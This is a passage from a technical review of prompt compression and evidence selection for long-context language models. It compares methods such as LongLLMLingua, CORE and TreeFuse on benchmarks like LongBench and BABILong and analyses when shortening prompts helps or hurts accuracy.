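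On the English part of LongBench, compressing prompts to at most 2,000 tokens with LongLLMLingua raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score from 44.0 to 48.3. It also cut the time per question, including compression, from 15.6 to 6.1 seconds. More than half of the gain in score came from the synthetic tasks, which rose from 37.8 to 53.0. One of these tasks is to find the paragraph that matches a summary, and LongLLMLingua does much of that search when it scores documents. Scores on single-document tasks rose by only 0.2.

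Tang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Compressor*, reran LongLLMLingua to compare it with their own method and got mixed results. With Llama 3 8B on NaturalQuestions, it gained 7 to 9 points when the answer was not first and nothing when it was. On LongBench, it scored 37.2 with prompts limited to 2,000 tokens, against 37.4 for the original prompts. On MuSiQue's multi-document questions, F1 fell from 25.3 to 23.5, although Jiang and colleagues had reported a rise from 45.8 to 51.2 with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

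### LongBench's own tests of retrieval and summaries

Bai and colleagues tested simpler ways of shortening the context when they introduced LongBench. For the question-answering tasks, they split each context into chunks and gave the model only those that a search method ranked closest to the question, either seven chunks of 200 words or three of 500. Searching with OpenAI's embeddings and keeping seven 200-word chunks worked best. The table compares this setup with BM25, a keyword search, at the same chunk size.

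| Model | Without retrieval | Embeddings | Relative change | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 40.7 | 39.9 | −2% | 30.3 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 19.9 | 24.0 | +21% | 17.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 36.1 | 34.4 | −5% | 25.7 |

Llama2's 21% gain from retrieval is weak evidence that irrelevant text had been hurting it. Its window holds only about 4,000 tokens, so the middle of long items had been cut out, and retrieval gave it relevant text from the missing part. The two models that could read most of the text gained nothing from retrieval on average.

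GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score fell only slightly with retrieval, but its scores on some datasets changed much more, in both directions. Retrieval raised its score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 37.7 to 44.9 and on MuSiQue from 26.9 to 30.4, but lowered it on HotpotQA from 51.6 to 46.6 and on the Chinese MultiFieldQA from 61.2 to 53.6.

For the summarization tasks, Bai and colleagues had each model summarize every chunk, then write a final summary from the chunk summaries. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score fell from 23.9 to 18.0, Llama2's from 18.5 to 8.6 and ChatGLM2's from 24.8 to 16.4. Scores rose on only one of the four datasets, the Chinese meetings of VCSUM, which they attribute to its longer texts. These losses don't count against the density claim, because a summarization task has little useless text to remove.

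### A compressor trained on the answers

LongLLMLingua's scores only estimate what will help the larger model. In *Less Is More*, Cui, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a compressor called CORE directly on whether the larger model answered correctly from its summaries. CORE, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, summarizes the retrieved documents in two sentences.

Training had two stages. CORE first learned to imitate summaries by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but only those that had improved the answer. If a summary had spoiled an answer that the model got right without it, the target was an empty summary. In the second stage, CORE wrote several summaries for each question, and an unchanged Qwen2.5-14B answered from each of them. The reward for a summary was

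reward = 1 if the answer matches exactly, otherwise 0, plus α × F1

where α is a weight that worked well between 0.2 and 0.5. Training then made the summaries with above-average rewards more likely.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches. Five documents came to about 730 tokens. LongLLMLingua kept about 150 of those tokens, and CORE's summaries had 32 to 49 tokens.

| Dataset | No documents | Five documents | LongLLMLingua | CORE |
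|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 21.4 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 41.0 |
| TriviaQA | 53.2 | 64.1 | 59.0 | 65.6 |
| HotpotQA | 21.1 | 33.0 | 28.0 | 33.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.1 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 36.7 |

LongLLMLingua lost 4.4 to 5.1 points on three datasets and almost nothing on the fourth. Its F1 scores fell by 1.6 to 6.0 points. CORE's summaries scored higher than the full documents on all four datasets, at 4% to 6% of their length. With ten documents, the summaries were 2% to 4% of the full length and scored 0.7 to 7.0 points higher.

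CORE's gains don't measure how much the removed text hurt performance. A summary can state the answer outright, so the compressor may be doing part of the reasoning, and it was trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on. When Cui and colleagues trained CORE on NaturalQuestions and tested it on HotpotQA, it scored 32.2%, slightly below the 33.0% for the full documents. The gains carried over to a different answering model, Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3, with no special training as a compressor, wrote summaries that removed over 90% of the text and did about as well as the full documents on three datasets and 1.7 points worse on 2WikiMultihopQA.

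### Why the results conflict

The experiments started from very different prompts. Jiang and colleagues used 20 passages, and the only one that contained the answer was often in a position where GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to miss it. Cui and colleagues used the top five search results, and at that length more text still helped. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions rose from 34.5% with one document to 38.0% with five and 38.7% with ten. A compressor therefore had little useless text to remove and could easily remove useful text.

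The choice of compression model also affects scores. Cui and colleagues ran LongLLMLingua with their 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of a seven-billion-parameter one. In the original LongLLMLingua experiments, replacing the seven-billion-parameter model with the much smaller GPT-2 lowered the LongBench average from 48.3 to 43.0, below the 44.0 for uncompressed prompts.

Newer models also read long prompts better, so compression can recover less performance. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (Xu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3 on three LongBench datasets. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the four models.

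| Method | Qasper | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 49.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| LongLLMLingua | 27.2 | 56.6 | 56.5 |
| Provence (removes sentences) | 47.2 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| BRIEF-Pro (writes a shorter text) | 48.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| TreeFuse | 50.3 | 71.2 | 73.1 |

LongLLMLingua now lost 13 to 22 points. Only TreeFuse, Xu and colleagues' method, scored higher than the full text. It has a model read the whole document once and divide it into a tree of sections with short descriptions. For each question, the model rates every section from 0 to 10 by its description, and a keyword search adds sections that contain a close match. The answering model gets the original text of the chosen sections and of the sections above them in the tree. This removed 58.55% of the text and raised scores by 1.7 points on average.

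Xu and colleagues also measured how much of each compressed text was evidence, which is close to information density, and how often the text contained all the evidence. On Qasper, BRIEF-Pro's text was 25.4% evidence and contained all the evidence for 73.7% of the questions. TreeFuse's text was only 9.3% evidence but contained all the evidence for 96.6% of the questions, and TreeFuse scored about two points higher. Completeness apparently mattered at least as much as density. But the completeness measure is very strict. BRIEF-Pro's completeness on HotpotQA was 0%, although the models still scored 68.2, either because rewritten evidence didn't count as a match or because the models knew some of the answers.

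### Removing only what is not evidence

A fairer test would remove useless text and keep all the evidence. Arjmandi did this for BABILong and three other tests whose evidence a program can identify. Arjmandi cut each item to 75%, 50% and 25% of its length, removing either the middle or only text outside the "signal", and calls the second method distractor-aware truncation.

The signal is a minimal part of the prompt that is enough to determine the right answer. In practice, a program picked out a somewhat larger set for each test:

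- **BABILong:** every sentence that states a fact, including facts about other people. Only book text could go.
- **GraphWalks:** every link that starts from a point within reach of the search. Arjmandi checked that the remaining links gave the right answer for all 550 items in the dataset.
- **MRCR:** all the identical requests and their replies, the opening example and the final request.
- **Oolong:** nothing in particular, because every line counts towards the total. Arjmandi instead recalculated the right answer for the lines that remained.

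Because the same items appeared at every length, Arjmandi could compare each item with itself, which cancels out differences in difficulty between items. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the items by how much their scores changed and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. Holm's correction sets a stricter standard to account for the many comparisons. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt shrank to a quarter of its length. An asterisk marks changes that were still significant after the correction.

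| Test (items) | Model | Middle removed | Only non-signal text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong (240) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.138* | +0.083* |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.175* | +0.104* |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.433* | +0.008 |
| | GPT-5.5 | −0.613* | +0.017 |
| GraphWalks (50) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.352* | +0.083 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.427* | 0.000 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.407* | −0.041 |
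| | GPT-5.5 | −0.397* | +0.040 |
| MRCR (50) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.088 | +0.198 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.655* | −0.112* |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.565* | −0.060 |
| Oolong (110) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.055 | −0.045 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | +0.018 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.045 | +0.027 |

When Arjmandi cut prompts to a quarter of their length by removing the middle, only 0.8% of BABILong items still contained all the facts, and 26% of GraphWalks and MRCR items still contained the relevant text. Even at three-quarters of the original length, only 7.9% of BABILong items were intact. If models perform worse on prompts shortened this way, the drop is mostly due to missing evidence.

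When the signal was kept, the losses nearly disappeared, but most of the expected gains did not occur. Only 2 of the 14 comparisons, Haiku and Sonnet on BABILong, improved significantly. Sonnet still lost 0.112 on MRCR, which Arjmandi attributes to links between conversation turns that the definition of the signal misses. Haiku gained 0.198 on MRCR, but this could be chance, since the test had 50 items and scores varied widely. On Oolong, neither way of cutting text changed scores much, because the correct answer changed with the text. A list a quarter as long was apparently no easier to count, though a test on 110 items could miss a difference of several points.

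Arjmandi attributes the flat results for Opus and GPT-5.5 on BABILong to both models already being at their ceiling. That fits GPT-5.5, which scored 0.93 on the full prompts, but not Opus, which scored 0.72. On questions that depend on two facts, Opus scored 0.90 without any book text and 0.40 with 32,000 tokens of it. Cutting those prompts to a quarter of their length while keeping every fact did not help, and Opus scored 0.35. Several thousand tokens of filler remained, and a small amount may cause most of the drop, as *The First Drop of Ink* found for distractors. Each of these scores comes from only 20 items.

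The prompts were also fairly short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens on BABILong and 68,000 on GraphWalks, so the results don't show what removing text would do in a prompt of a million tokens. GPT-5.5 was run on only two of the four tests.

### Stronger and weaker models

Weaker models tend to gain more from shortened prompts. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models the same 500 HotpotQA questions, once with all ten paragraphs and once with the same compressed text for every model. The compressor, RECOMP, had been trained on HotpotQA. With the compressed text, the model that had scored lowest on the full paragraphs gained 23.8 points, while the one that had scored highest lost 0.2. The gap between them shrank from 31.8 points to 7.8.

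A weak model has more wrong answers to correct, but the pattern remained when Panthi and Abdelfattah allowed for this. It also appeared on MuSiQue, though that comparison favors compression because the full-length prompt contained only the first eight of up to 20 paragraphs, while the compressor could use all of them.

Compression raised scores on HotpotQA by an average of 7.4 points, correcting 19.1% of all answers but making 35.7% of the previously correct ones wrong. On NaturalQuestions, four of the five compression settings lowered the average score by 1.9 to 2.7 points.

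The four models that Xu and colleagues tested fit the pattern only loosely. Kimi-K2.6, which had the lowest scores on the full text, gained 3.8 points with TreeFuse. But Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model, gained 1.5 points, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.4.

Shortening the prompt may have raised Haiku's BABILong score as much by helping it follow the strict reply format as by helping it find the facts. Each answer is one of six places, so guessing would score about 0.17, and Haiku scored only 0.20 on the full prompts.

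### What a selector's mistakes cost

Arjmandi's program could find the evidence because it knew how each test was built. A real selector has to guess. Suppose that a model scores *F* on the full prompt, *S* on a shortened prompt that keeps the evidence, and *M* on one that has lost it. If the selector keeps the evidence for a share *r* of the questions, the average score after shortening is

*r* × *S* + (1 − *r*) × *M*

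This is at least as high as *F* only if *r* is at least (*F* − *M*) ÷ (*S* − *M*). Arjmandi's BABILong scores give a rough idea of this break-even share if *M* is the score after removing the middle.

| Model | Full prompt (*F*) | Quarter, facts kept (*S*) | Quarter, middle removed (*M*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 | 0.158 | 62% |
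| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.283 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 | 0.308 | 97% |

A selector that drops the evidence for one question in ten would raise the scores of Haiku and Sonnet on this test and lower those of Opus and GPT-5.5. Even a perfect selector would improve the two stronger models by so little that the difference could be due to chance, which would leave cost and speed as the only reasons to shorten their prompts.

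Real selectors often fall short of 97%. On the 20-passage NaturalQuestions test, Tang and colleagues found that LongLLMLingua's document score ranked the passage with the answer first for 67.1% of the questions, in the top five for 88.7% and in the top ten for 95.4%. The budget example keeps ten documents, so it would lose the evidence for about one question in 20 before the program removed any tokens. Selectors are more likely to miss evidence when a question needs several passages. If two passages each have an independent 88.7% chance of being in the top five, both are there for only 79% of questions. The choice of search method can lower scores more than irrelevant text does. In the LongBench experiments, switching from embeddings to keyword search lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by almost ten points.

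A compressor that writes its own text can also add errors. In an example from *EffComp* (2026), two such compressors wrote context that was false or irrelevant to the question, and the model answered wrongly. LongLLMLingua (758 tokens) and the paper's own method (88 tokens) were faithful to the retrieved passages. One chosen example doesn't show how often this happens. But a false summary may do more harm than the text it replaces, because it acts like the contradicting passages in *MisleadQA* and the model no longer has the original to check it against.
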